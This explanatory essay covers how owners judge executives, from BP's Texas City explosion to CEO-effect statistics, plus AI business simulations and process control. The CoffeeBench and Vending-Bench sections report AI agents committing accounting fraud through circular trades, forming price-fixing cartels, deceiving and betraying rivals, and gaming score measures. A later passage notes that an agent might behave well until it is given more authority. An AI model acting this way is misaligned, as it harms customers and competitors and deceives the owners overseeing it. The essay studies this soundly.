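Managers say they would behave much as the model predicts. In a survey of 401 financial executives published by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal in 2005, about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55% would delay a new project to meet the target, even if that slightly reduced the company's value, and 78% would give up some value to make earnings smoother. The survey did not measure how much value managers actually sacrifice.

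Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) measured something close to Stein's π: how much of a chief executive's stock and options was about to become free to sell. When the amount was large, companies' research spending grew more slowly. Boards had mostly set the dates when the stock and options became sellable years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to have coincided with poor investment prospects by chance.

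Comparisons of listed and private companies have given conflicting results. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries, assuming that private owners feel less pressure over quarterly results. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Naomi Feldman, Laura Kawano and colleagues (2021) used tax returns, which cover private companies far more completely, and found that listed companies invested more, particularly in research, and that companies shifted their investment towards research after listing.

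Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2017 that the worry about short-termism is overstated. Critics had been saying since around 1980 that American companies were underinvesting in their future. If they had been right, profits should have collapsed by then, but they were close to record levels as a share of the economy. Investors also pay high prices for young companies that will lose money for years, and if established companies were short-sighted, private equity funds could make easy profits by buying them and running them better. Kaplan's argument is strong evidence against a general disaster but weaker evidence about any one plant, and high profits could also come from weak competition.

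Stephen Terry (2023) found that companies that only just met analysts' forecasts had slower growth in research spending, and that managers who only just missed them received lower pay. In Terry's model of the American economy, the pressure to meet forecasts slows growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1% of output after 20 years. The pressure also has the benefit of restraining managers who would otherwise overspend on research for their own ends. Judging managers by current earnings therefore seems to do modest harm across listed companies as a whole, though this average could hide a few companies where neglect leads to a catastrophe.

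### Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City made over $1 billion in 2004, its most profitable year. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit there pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for over three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed, shot out of an outdated vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The accident killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

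BP judged the refinery's safety mainly by how often people got hurt. Half of the site's bonus depended on measures of cost and a tenth on safety. For 2003 and 2004, the safety part depended only on the yearly rate of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, which leaves out deaths. In July 2004 the site's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. Three people died at the refinery that year, and BP still raised the bonuses there.

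Most injuries at a refinery come from accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes. A manager can prevent many of them with training and seat belts, but these don't stop pipes from corroding. Explosions are so rare that they hardly affect the injury rate in a normal year. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its plants were under control.

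Meanwhile the equipment was getting worse. BP's analysts reported in 2002 that maintenance spending at Texas City had fallen 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco, and linked the refinery's poor condition to the cuts. After BP took over in 1999, it sought a further 25% cut in running costs. Its refining leaders ordered another 25% budget cut for 2005, and the site's manager got less than half of that money restored.

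The number of leaks rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. If leaks were independent of each other, chance would typically move a yearly count of that size by only 20 or 25, so the increase was too large to be chance. BP was tracking the number of leaks at the time. But the injury rate was falling, and a senior safety executive told investigators that BP's leaders had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back for that reason.

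OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, similarly concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare but catastrophic accidents.

Workers knew of dangers that neither number measured. In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The consultants also noted that managers found it more acceptable to delay spending on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". The site's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

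The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel did not find enough evidence to conclude that BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs, so it would be too simple to say that BP's managers traded lives for bonuses. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, although much of the increase went to repairing breakdowns. Investigators who work backward from an explosion will also find warnings that might have led to nothing elsewhere.

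Still, people at the refinery did respond to what BP paid them for. In 2003, BP removed from the bonus formula a measure of how promptly the site completed its process safety tasks, which are meant to prevent leaks, fires and explosions. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager in charge of the programme linked the fall to the change. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this pattern.

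### Circular trades in CoffeeBench

A machine would not need a bonus to behave like this, because its owners could tell it which number to raise. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI agents do with such an instruction. Six agents ran two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers in a simulated market for 90 days. They could message each other, haggle and trade anything with anyone. Each firm began with $7,000 in cash, and each agent's instruction was to maximise its own net income.

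The researchers had eight models each run one roaster three times, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, ran the other five firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also earned the most running the roaster, with an average profit of $15,925. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made $14,369, and three of the eight models earned less than a simple rule-based program, which made $3,163. None of the tested agents cheated or even contacted the rival roaster.

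The researchers then ran 30-day simulations in which both roasters had a target that no model had reached honestly in that time. In one version of the instruction, they told the agent to reach $20,000 of revenue and threatened to replace it if it missed the target. They also told it that profit was irrelevant and left the method up to it. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster throughout, and four models took turns running the other.

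When GPT-6 Astra ran both agents, each sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 of revenue and ended up with as much coffee as before. Accountants call this a circular trade, and human managers have used it to commit fraud.

Another version replaced revenue with a profit target of $8,000, and the agents inflated that too. Each sold the other a kilogram of raw coffee for $12,000. The coffee had cost about $7, so each booked a profit of almost $12,000 and recorded the kilogram it had bought as stock worth $12,000. One agent then turned down real orders from both retailers, because filling them would have meant roasting the expensive kilogram first.

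| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, stock valued at cost | Profit target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All runs with an inflated circular trade | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

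Revaluing unsold stock at recent market prices removed most of the gain from circular trades at inflated prices, and such trades became rare. The two GPT-6 Astra agents then tried to influence the market price itself. Near the end, they stopped selling their better coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

Under the revenue target, adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning of an audit or a ban on sham transactions, also ended the inflated trades. But the agents then pursued revenue by selling real coffee below cost. With the audit warning, the first roaster's average revenue halved to $17,252, short of the target, and its profit fell from $187 to a loss of $2,065. Pursuing the revenue target honestly would therefore have left the roaster's owner worse off than the fraud did, at least until someone discovered the fraud.

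Each pairing had only three runs, and the instruction practically invited the agents to ignore everything except the target, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat in a real company. Still, the experiment shows that the same model can behave well with one objective and commit accounting fraud with another. It also shows that an agent can do well in business without cheating, since the model that earned the most refused every proposal to cheat.

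### Price-fixing in Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, uses an objective that is harder to fault. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with unreliable suppliers. The agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The research group Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

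In a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can e-mail each other. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their other deceptive behaviour, but made much less money. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had partly returned to the earlier models' behaviour. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude.

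Fable 5's written reasoning described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, the model proposed presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". Despite this scheming, Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

In the results Andon Labs released that summer, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a busy San Francisco street. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). (The $63,000 estimate is for a machine without these competitors, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

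Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes one of Sol's betrayals. All three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles and always choose the cheapest. At the agreed price, each machine sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If one machine charges a cent less, it sells all 300 and makes $192.

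A year-end balance is very close to what the owner of a vending machine wants, and is a far better measure than revenue. But price-fixing is illegal, and competition authorities often take years to uncover a cartel and fine its members. Like cutting maintenance, joining a cartel raises this year's profit but creates a small chance of a large loss later. A real owner would also have to deal with suppliers and customers who remembered being cheated.

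The agents may have behaved differently because they suspected that nobody would get hurt. Fable 5 considered not paying refunds because its customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said it was unclear whether the models realised they were in an experiment. An agent might therefore behave better or worse with a real company than it does in a simulation.

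### Measures that come closer

A proxy can work if it follows the real result closely and is hard to improve without improving that result. The injury rate does not closely follow the risk of explosions, and revenue in CoffeeBench met neither condition. Several measures of industrial plant do better, although someone could distort each of them.

| Measure | What it helps to predict | How the number could improve without the plant improving |
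|---|---|---|
| Energy used per tonne | Running costs | Make products that need less energy |
| Thickness of a pipe wall or furnace lining | Leaks and run-outs | Measure where wear is slow |
| Number of leaks | Fires and explosions | Stop reporting small ones |
| Overdue inspections | Hidden damage | Extend the deadlines |
| Time spent outside safe operating limits | Accidents during operation | Widen the limits |

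Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong, from leading indicators, which check whether safeguards are in place. They recommend using both, because each can mislead by itself. At Texas City, overdue inspections fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, while leaks increased in the second half of that period. Anyone tracking only overdue inspections would have thought the refinery was getting safer.

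The figures also depend on who collects them. BP's data for its Cherry Point refinery in Washington State show no overdue inspections in 2002, but an audit team that year found 89 safety valves, 81 vessels and 37 tanks overdue for inspection. According to Texas City's safety plan, staff were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences". A bonus for fewer leaks would have given them another reason not to report them.

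Automatic records are harder to distort. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the same tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three quarters of start-ups. The refinery's computers recorded this, but operators didn't report it and managers didn't check the records. These readings had clear strengths as a proxy, because start-ups happened fairly often, the computers logged the level automatically, and overfilling the tower caused the disaster. Since 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, has published a standard set of indicators that runs from serious leaks down to breaches of safe limits and missed maintenance tasks.

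An AI agent could read all of those records, which no plant manager has time to do. Its owners would have to keep it from changing the sensors, limits or inspection schedule that produced its score, as CoffeeBench's researchers stopped the agents from setting the value of stock. The owners would also have to expect it to look for any remaining way to influence its score, as the two GPT-6 Astra agents did with the market price.

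With those precautions, an owner could reward an executive for looking after a plant without waiting to see whether it fails. Physical measures are much less useful for deciding which plant to build. Lining thickness and leak counts, for example, would not have helped Cleveland-Cliffs choose between hydrogen and coal at Middletown.

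## How long it takes to tell a good executive from a lucky one

An owner with good physical measurements can tell whether an executive is looking after a plant. But to judge whether the executive chooses well between plants, prices and markets, the owner has to rely mostly on the company's yearly results, which reflect luck as well as skill. A short calculation shows how many years of results it takes to tell the two apart.

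### The square-root rule

Suppose an executive adds μ points a year to the company's return on assets (profit as a percentage of the value of everything the company owns), compared with what an average executive would have achieved in the same job. Luck raises or lowers each year's result by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. If one year's luck has nothing to do with the next year's, the average over n years has a standard error of σ/√n. Statisticians call the average divided by its standard error the t-statistic, and for this executive it comes to about

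t ≈ μ/(σ/√n) = (μ/σ) × √n

Researchers usually treat a t of 2 as fair evidence, because someone with no skill would reach it only about one time in 44. Setting t to 2 gives the number of years needed:

n = (2σ/μ)²

For a trading strategy, μ/σ is the annual Sharpe ratio, as Gundersen explains in *The Sharpe Ratio* (2022). A trading system with a ratio of 4, close to the median that Baron and colleagues found in S&P 500 futures, takes (2/4)² = 0.25 years, or three months, to distinguish from a lucky one. An executive who adds 1 point a year, against noise of 5 points, takes (2 × 5/1)² = 100 years.

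Owners would care about that point. At a steelmaker with €10 billion of assets, it is worth €100 million a year.

After a century, this executive still has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because luck typically moves the t-statistic about 1 above or below its expected value. Reaching an 80% chance takes about 200 years. Over five years, a more typical term, the expected t-statistic is 0.45. If one executive adds a point a year and another loses a point a year, the worse one will have the better five-year average about one time in four.

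The rule assumes that each year's luck is independent of other years', which is often untrue in heavy industry because steel prices can stay high or low for several years. Lo warned in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (2002) that simple square-root scaling is not valid in general, and *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018) raises the same objection for returns that depend on earlier returns. If each year's luck has a correlation of 0.3 with the year before, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.3 again for each additional year of separation, the 100 years become about 186. The rule also assumes that the board knows what an average executive would have achieved, but the board can only estimate this.

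### Skill and the number of bets

In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold published a formula that fund managers call the fundamental law of active management, and the CFA Institute still teaches it to investment analysts:

IR = IC × √BR

IR, the information ratio, is like the Sharpe ratio but measures returns against a benchmark such as a market index. IC, the information coefficient, is the correlation between an investor's forecasts and the actual outcomes, so it is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect foresight. BR, breadth, is the number of independent bets the investor makes in a year.

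Combined with the square-root rule, the law says that t is about IC multiplied by the square root of all the bets made so far. A trading program with an IC of 0.05, barely better than guesswork, needs 1,600 bets to reach a t of 2. An executive with an IC of 0.5 needs only 16. But if the program makes 6,400 independent bets a year, it finishes in three months, while an executive who makes one big investment decision every three years takes 48 years. (The law is an approximation that works best when the IC is small, so the 48 years are only a rough figure.)

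Bets add to breadth only if they are independent. A program that buys 500 different shares because it expects the whole market to rise has made roughly one bet. Executives also make many smaller decisions, such as those about hiring and prices, which add to their breadth. But the company's accounts combine the results, so a board can't use each result as separate evidence.

### Learning from delayed rewards

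A computer program that learns by trial and error has the same difficulty. It becomes more likely to repeat a choice when good results have followed that choice. Suppose a choice improves the result by 1 point on average, and luck moves the result by 5. If the program receives a separate result for each decision, about 100 tries will show that the choice is good.

Now suppose the program makes 100 decisions and receives only their total score. The good choice still adds 1 point, but the luck in all 100 decisions obscures it. If the luck in each decision is independent, the combined noise grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so it is now 50 points. The program needs about 10,000 totals to learn what it could have learned from 100 separate results. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

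Game-playing programs partly avoid the long wait for results by learning to estimate, from any position, how likely they are to win. The estimate changes after each move, so the program can learn from a bad move before the game ends. But the estimate is only a proxy, and the program has to correct it against finished games. It can play millions of games against itself in a few days. A steelmaker would have to correct its estimates against finished 20-year investments, and it has very few of them.

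Bad luck can also stop a program from learning, as it did with the simulated traders that Dou and colleagues studied. A program that lost money on one hydrogen plant might never build another.

### How much chief executives matter

If executives differ greatly in skill, it takes less time to tell them apart by their results. Nobody can run the obvious experiment of moving chief executives between companies at random, as Diamond (2026) points out, so researchers study executives who change companies of their own accord.

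*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 top managers across about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had worked for at least three years at each of two companies. The economists first predicted each company's return on assets from its identity, its size and the year. Adding the managers' identities improved the prediction modestly, raising the share of variation explained from 72% to 77%, adjusted for the number of managers added. A manager in the top quarter was associated with a return about 3 percentage points higher, and one in the bottom quarter with a return about 3 points lower.

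Some of this carried over from job to job. If a manager's first company earned 1 point more than predicted, the second earned 0.31 points more. As a check, Bertrand and Schoar pretended that each manager had joined the second company three years early, and the figure fell to 0.02. Managers' habits carried over much more reliably, with figures of 0.74 for cash holdings and 0.80 for the share of earnings paid out as dividends. A board hiring from outside can therefore predict a new executive's style better than the company's future profits. Bertrand and Schoar do not claim that the managers caused the differences, because companies choose whom to hire and may pick an executive who suits changes already under way.

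Other researchers estimate the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in companies' performance associated with who is in charge. Markus Fitza, a management researcher, argued in 2014 that most of it could be due to chance. He measured an effect of 17.7% in data on large American companies. When he replaced their results with random numbers, which no executive could have influenced, he still found an effect of 13.3%. He estimated the part he could clearly distinguish from chance at 3.9% to 5.0%.

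Random numbers produce an apparent CEO effect because few executives stay long enough for their luck to average out. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise with 3,627 chief executives and 20,348 company-years, an average of 5.6 years each. The average of 5.6 random numbers has 1/5.6, or 18%, of the variance of a single one. This matches the result from their random data, where the statistical model "explained" 18% of the variation and attributed 11 percentage points of that to the executives. In Carrier Management (2015), Fitza suggested that an average tenure of four years may be too short for luck to even out.

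Quigley and Graffin replied that Fitza had used the wrong statistics. A standard correction for the number of executives in the model cuts the CEO effect to zero in the random data but leaves 13% in the real data. They prefer a multilevel model, which groups executives within companies and companies within industries. That model gave a CEO effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

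That reply deals with luck that changes every year, but some luck lasts as long as an executive's tenure. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. They argue that such luck hides skill as often as it exaggerates it, so it should cancel out over many executives. It would cancel out in an average, but the CEO effect measures the spread of executives' results, and luck that is independent of skill always widens that spread. If skill and tenure-long luck each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the results will have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Fitza (2017) answered in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use.

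A later replication found a high CEO effect in a much larger sample, according to FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*. But more data cannot settle the argument if luck and tenure coincide in the new data too.

How long a board has to wait depends heavily on which estimate is right. In the multilevel model, executives' contributions have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points of return on assets, and the yearly noise is about 5.7 points. An executive one standard deviation above average, better than about five in six, would need about nine years to reach a t-statistic of 2. If the true effect is the 3.9% to 5.0% that Fitza first estimated, the standard deviation is only 1.6 to 1.8 points, and an executive one standard deviation above average would need roughly 40 to 50 years.

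In these figures, each year's results also count toward whoever was in charge that year. When Quigley and Graffin matched executives with results two or three years later, the measured effect was much smaller. A new furnace takes at least three years to build, so in studies of this kind much of its profit would be credited to the next chief executive.

### Evidence from hospital stays

Illness is closer to an experiment, because it usually removes an executive for reasons unrelated to the business. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. A chief executive's ten-day stay in hospital cut the company's operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of the average. The effect was about half as large when another senior manager was admitted. The time away from work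 was much longer than the hospital stay. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 working days that year, against seven for those who were never admitted.

Bennedsen and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis with illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress, in case poor company performance was making executives ill. The results were also similar for the deadliest diseases, for which few people would put off treatment until business was slow.

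The study is good evidence that companies suffer when the chief executive is away, but weaker evidence of how much a good chief executive differs from an average one. A factory would also lose money if its only electrician fell ill, even if every electrician in the country were equally competent. The effects were larger in family firms and in companies without a board, which depend more on one person than a listed steelmaker does.

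### Whether boards mistake luck for skill

Boards can't wait decades, so they set pay and dismiss executives on the evidence they have. In 2001 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that oil executives were paid for luck. Their pay rose as much when the oil price lifted their company's value as when the value rose for other reasons.

*Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* (Davis and Hausman, 2018) found the same pattern at 78 American oil and gas producers between 1992 and 2016. A 10% rise in the oil price went with a 2% rise in executives' pay, and pay rose more when oil rose than it fell when oil fell. The link remained after Davis and Hausman, in *As Luck Would Have It*, allowed for companies' spending on labour and equipment. This makes it less likely that executives were paid more only because a high oil price led to more drilling and so more work. The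 link was weaker at companies with more independent directors, which suggests that some executives influence their own pay.

Executives may lose their jobs because of bad luck. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) studied 3,365 chief executive departures between 1993 and 2009 and classed 875 as forced. When an industry's performance fell from the best tenth to the worst tenth, the chance of a forced departure doubled. Most of the extra dismissals were of executives who were also doing worse than their rivals, and who might have kept their jobs in a better year.

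Boards might have good reason to dismiss executives when their industry does badly, since a downturn can reveal weaknesses that a boom hides. In *Luck and CEO Turnover*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and two colleagues dispute that boards do this at all. They report that the industry effect appears only under a particular combination of modelling choices, including reliance on press reports to identify who was fired. In almost all their models, boards judged executives against their industry, as they should. The evidence that boards reward luck is therefore stronger for pay than for dismissals.

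An AI agent that learned from its company's profit could make the same mistake. If it bought a rival and the oil price rose soon after, it would learn from the higher profit to buy more rivals.

### One AI in charge of many firms

A single AI system running many firms at once, as Byrnes imagines, could gather a century of results in a year only if the firms' luck were independent. Firms share interest rates, energy prices and recessions, so their good and bad years tend to arrive together.

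If every pair of firms has results with correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n firms is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The n firms therefore provide as much evidence as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A hundred firms with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 4.8 independent firms (100/20.8), so the 100 years needed to detect a 1-point contribution fall to about 21. Adding more firms hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 5, which is 1 divided by the correlation.

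| Number of firms | Years needed, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 28 | 55 |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 21 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |

An owner can tell much sooner whether the AI is better by leaving some of the firms under human management. Suppose the owner of 100 similar businesses randomly assigns 50 of them to the AI. A recession hits both groups equally, so it does not affect the difference between them. With the same correlation of 0.2, the owner would need only about three years to detect a 1-point advantage. Nobody can run this experiment with human executives, because no person can take over 50 companies on the same day.

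Even so, the AI's firms would share some luck that the human-run firms would not. If the AI believed that hydrogen would soon be cheap, it might order hydrogen plants at all 50 of its firms, which would amount to a single bet. If such common judgements add a correlation of just 0.05 among the AI's firms, telling skill from luck would take about eight years instead of three.

The experiment suits shops, restaurants and petrol stations better than steelworks, because no owner has 100 similar steelmakers to divide at random. The calculation also assumes that each year's profit reflects that year's skill. If the AI's main contribution is a plant that starts to earn money in year four, adding more firms won't produce the first results any sooner.

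The AI may not last that long either. Developers often replace their leading models within months, and a new version can behave differently in business, as Andon Labs found with successive Claude models. A 20-year record would mostly cover models no longer in use.

### Comparing with rivals

Boards can shorten the wait by using more than the company's own profit. In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström worked out which other information belongs in an executive's pay, a result that economists call the informativeness principle. Let x be the company's profit, y some other observable quantity, such as its rivals' profit, and a the executive's effort. If f(x, y; a) is the probability of seeing x and y together, the best pay w satisfies

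1/u′(w) = λ + κ × f_a/f

Here u′(w) is the value the executive places on one more euro, f_a is the rate at which f changes with effort, and λ and κ are constants. The ratio f_a/f measures how strongly the evidence points to extra effort. Pay should depend on y only if y changes that ratio.

Rivals' profit normally passes this test even though the executive doesn't control it. A 12% return suggests good work if rivals earned 6%, but only average work if they also earned 12%. The oil price passes for the same reason, and a board should use it to take luck out of pay. An AI agent may not need the extra pay that a cautious person wants for bearing risk, but these comparisons would still help its owners learn about its skill faster.

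If the company's luck has a correlation of r with its rivals' average luck, the best comparison with those rivals reduces the noise from σ to σ√(1 − r²). At r = 0.8, noise of 5 points falls to 3, and the time needed to tell the executive's skill from luck falls from 100 years to 36.

Finding a fair comparison is hard. Davis and Hausman note that studies of whether boards already make such comparisons disagree, depending on how the researchers define the rivals, and that boards have some freedom to choose which rivals they use. A steelmaker with its own ore mines and a long power contract may have no close match. In an industry with few companies, an executive can also look better by harming the others. A price war that lowers the company's result by 1 point and its rivals' by 3 counts as a 2-point success.

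### Forecasts and reasons

An owner can use the Brier score to grade an executive's short-term forecasts, such as whether construction will finish on time. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

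Suppose an executive gives an 80% chance to events that happen 80% of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16, against 0.25 for somebody who always says 50%. It takes about 28 independent forecasts to separate the two with a t-statistic of 2, and an AI agent could supply that many in a week. It takes about 256 forecasts to separate the same executive from one who says 70% about the same events, so scoring forecasts exposes a bad forecaster sooner than it ranks good ones.

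A good forecaster may still be a poor executive if they can predict that a project will be late but can't think of a better one. Executives also influence some of the events they predict. A manager who wants a good forecasting score can predict a late opening date for a plant and then make sure it opens no earlier.

Reviewers can also assess an executive's reasons for a decision, using only what the executive could have known at the time. This keeps luck out of the assessment, but reviewers may prefer a persuasive argument to a sound one, and they are least reliable when an executive proposes something new. There is some evidence that informed outsiders can recognise skill. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth found that share price movements after the deaths of chief executives predicted changes in the companies' operating performance, which suggests that shareholders had known which executives were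 helping. The shareholders could follow an executive's decisions as well as the yearly profit, whereas the 100-year calculation applies to someone who looks only at the accounts.

An AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but an owner can test them by starting it afresh with one fact changed. Suppose an agent recommends rebuilding a coal-based furnace at Middletown because no hydrogen will be available. The owner can start it again with the same files plus a signed hydrogen contract. If it still recommends coal, but for a different reason, its first explanation was probably incomplete. This test doesn't work with a human executive, who would remember giving the first answer and might stick to it out of pride.

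### Trials on past and simulated cases

The same ability to start again makes trials far more useful with an AI. An owner can run two agents in the same simulated steel market, with identical price shocks, and compare their profits. If each run has noise of 5 points and the shared shocks give the two agents' noise a correlation of 0.9, the owner needs about 20 pairs of runs to detect a 1-point difference between them. Without shared shocks, the owner would need about 200 pairs. A company could also put several human candidates through the same simulated year, but they would get tired and would recognise the market the second time.

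Rerunning an agent mainly averages out the agent's own randomness. A thousand runs of the Middletown decision would show how often the agent chooses coal, but not whether coal is the right choice. To measure judgement, an owner needs many different cases and a simulator whose prices, customers and breakdowns behave like real ones.

Past cases are real, but an AI may have read how they ended. An agent that chooses coal at Middletown today may just be remembering that Cleveland-Cliffs cancelled its hydrogen plan. Testers can use cases that ended after the agent's training. They can also disguise the names and dates, but a well-informed model could still recognise the company. Testers can also see only how the option the company took turned out, so they have to estimate what would have happened under the other one.

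When an owner picks the best performer from a group, its results tend to overstate its skill. If an owner tests 100 equally good versions of an agent, the luckiest will typically have a t-statistic of about 2.5 relative to the rest. Investors face the same problem when they test trading strategies on past prices. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) describes a common remedy, which is to halve the reported Sharpe ratio. A better remedy is to retest the winning agent on cases that weren't used to choose it.

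### Widening authority in stages

An owner can also start an executive on small decisions and allow larger ones as its record improves. An agent might first buy scrap within a price limit, then plan maintenance, and later propose investments. Small decisions come often, and mistakes in them do limited damage. If the agent makes 300 purchases without a serious error, the owner can be 95% confident that it makes such errors in fewer than about 1 in 100 purchases.

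Companies promote people in much the same way, but an AI's authority is easier to set precisely. Software can block any order above a limit, and the owner can lower the limit later without causing resentment or a resignation.

An agent's record covers only the kinds of decisions it has made. Buying scrap well is weak evidence that it would choose the right furnace, and a system that wanted more authority would have reason to behave well until it was given that authority. An owner can therefore require human approval for the largest investments long after handing over the smaller ones.

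## Which decisions in a factory or plant are already automated

Running a steelworks takes thousands of small decisions a day about valves, temperatures and schedules, and most of them have a measurable result within minutes or hours. Software has handled part of this work automatically for decades, which engineers call process control. Steelmakers rarely have to choose a furnace, and the sceptics have a good case about that decision, but their case does not extend to everything a steelmaker does.

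### From seconds to decades

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes four layers of control in a typical processing plant. These are the first four rows below, and the other rows add the slower decisions made above those layers.

| Decision | How often | Result to measure | Who or what usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve positions | Every second | Flow, pressure, temperature, level | Simple automatic controllers |
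| Targets for those controllers | Every minute | Distance from the desired state and from safety limits | Predictive or learned controllers |
| Cheapest way to run one unit | Every hour | Fuel used, yield | Optimising software |
| Cheapest way to run the whole plant | Every day | Cost and output | Optimising software, using people's production plans |
| Production schedule | Days to weeks | Orders delivered, stock, waiting time | Software and planners |
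| Major maintenance | Months to years | Wear, leaks, breakdowns | Managers, with forecasts from software |
| New plant or closure | Years to decades | Profit, mostly forecast | Executives and the board |

In the automated layers, each program gets its goal from the layer above. A valve controller holds a column at 80°C because another program set that temperature to minimize the cost of meeting a plan that people had made. None of these programs has to work out the company's goals. A chief executive does, because the owners ask for profit and leave nearly everything else open.

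Scheduling is partly automated. *Gwangyang Steelworks Establishes AI-Based High-Efficiency Hot Metal Supply System* (Heo, 2021) reports that the South Korean steelmaker POSCO had already automated most scheduling at its Gwangyang works. Staff still scheduled deliveries of molten iron from the blast furnaces manually, so POSCO developed an AI system for that too.

### How model predictive control works

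The minute-by-minute layer often uses model predictive control. *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*, by Badgwell and Qin, reports that this method is most common in refineries and chemical plants. The controller predicts how the plant will respond to different sequences of settings, chooses the sequence with the lowest cost within the plant's limits, applies only the first step, and then repeats the process with new measurements.

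Take a heater that is 10 degrees too cold. Engineers have tested it and found that opening the fuel valve by one point adds one degree in the first minute and another in the second. The controller can move the valve by u₁ now and by u₂ a minute later, so it predicts these errors after one minute and after two:

e₁ = −10 + u₁

e₂ = −10 + 2u₁ + u₂

It then looks for the moves that make the following cost as small as possible:

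e₁² + e₂² + u₁² + u₂²

The first two terms penalise missing the target, and the last two penalise large valve movements, which can upset the rest of the unit. The best plan is to open the valve by 5 points now and keep it there, which brings the heater to its target in two minutes.

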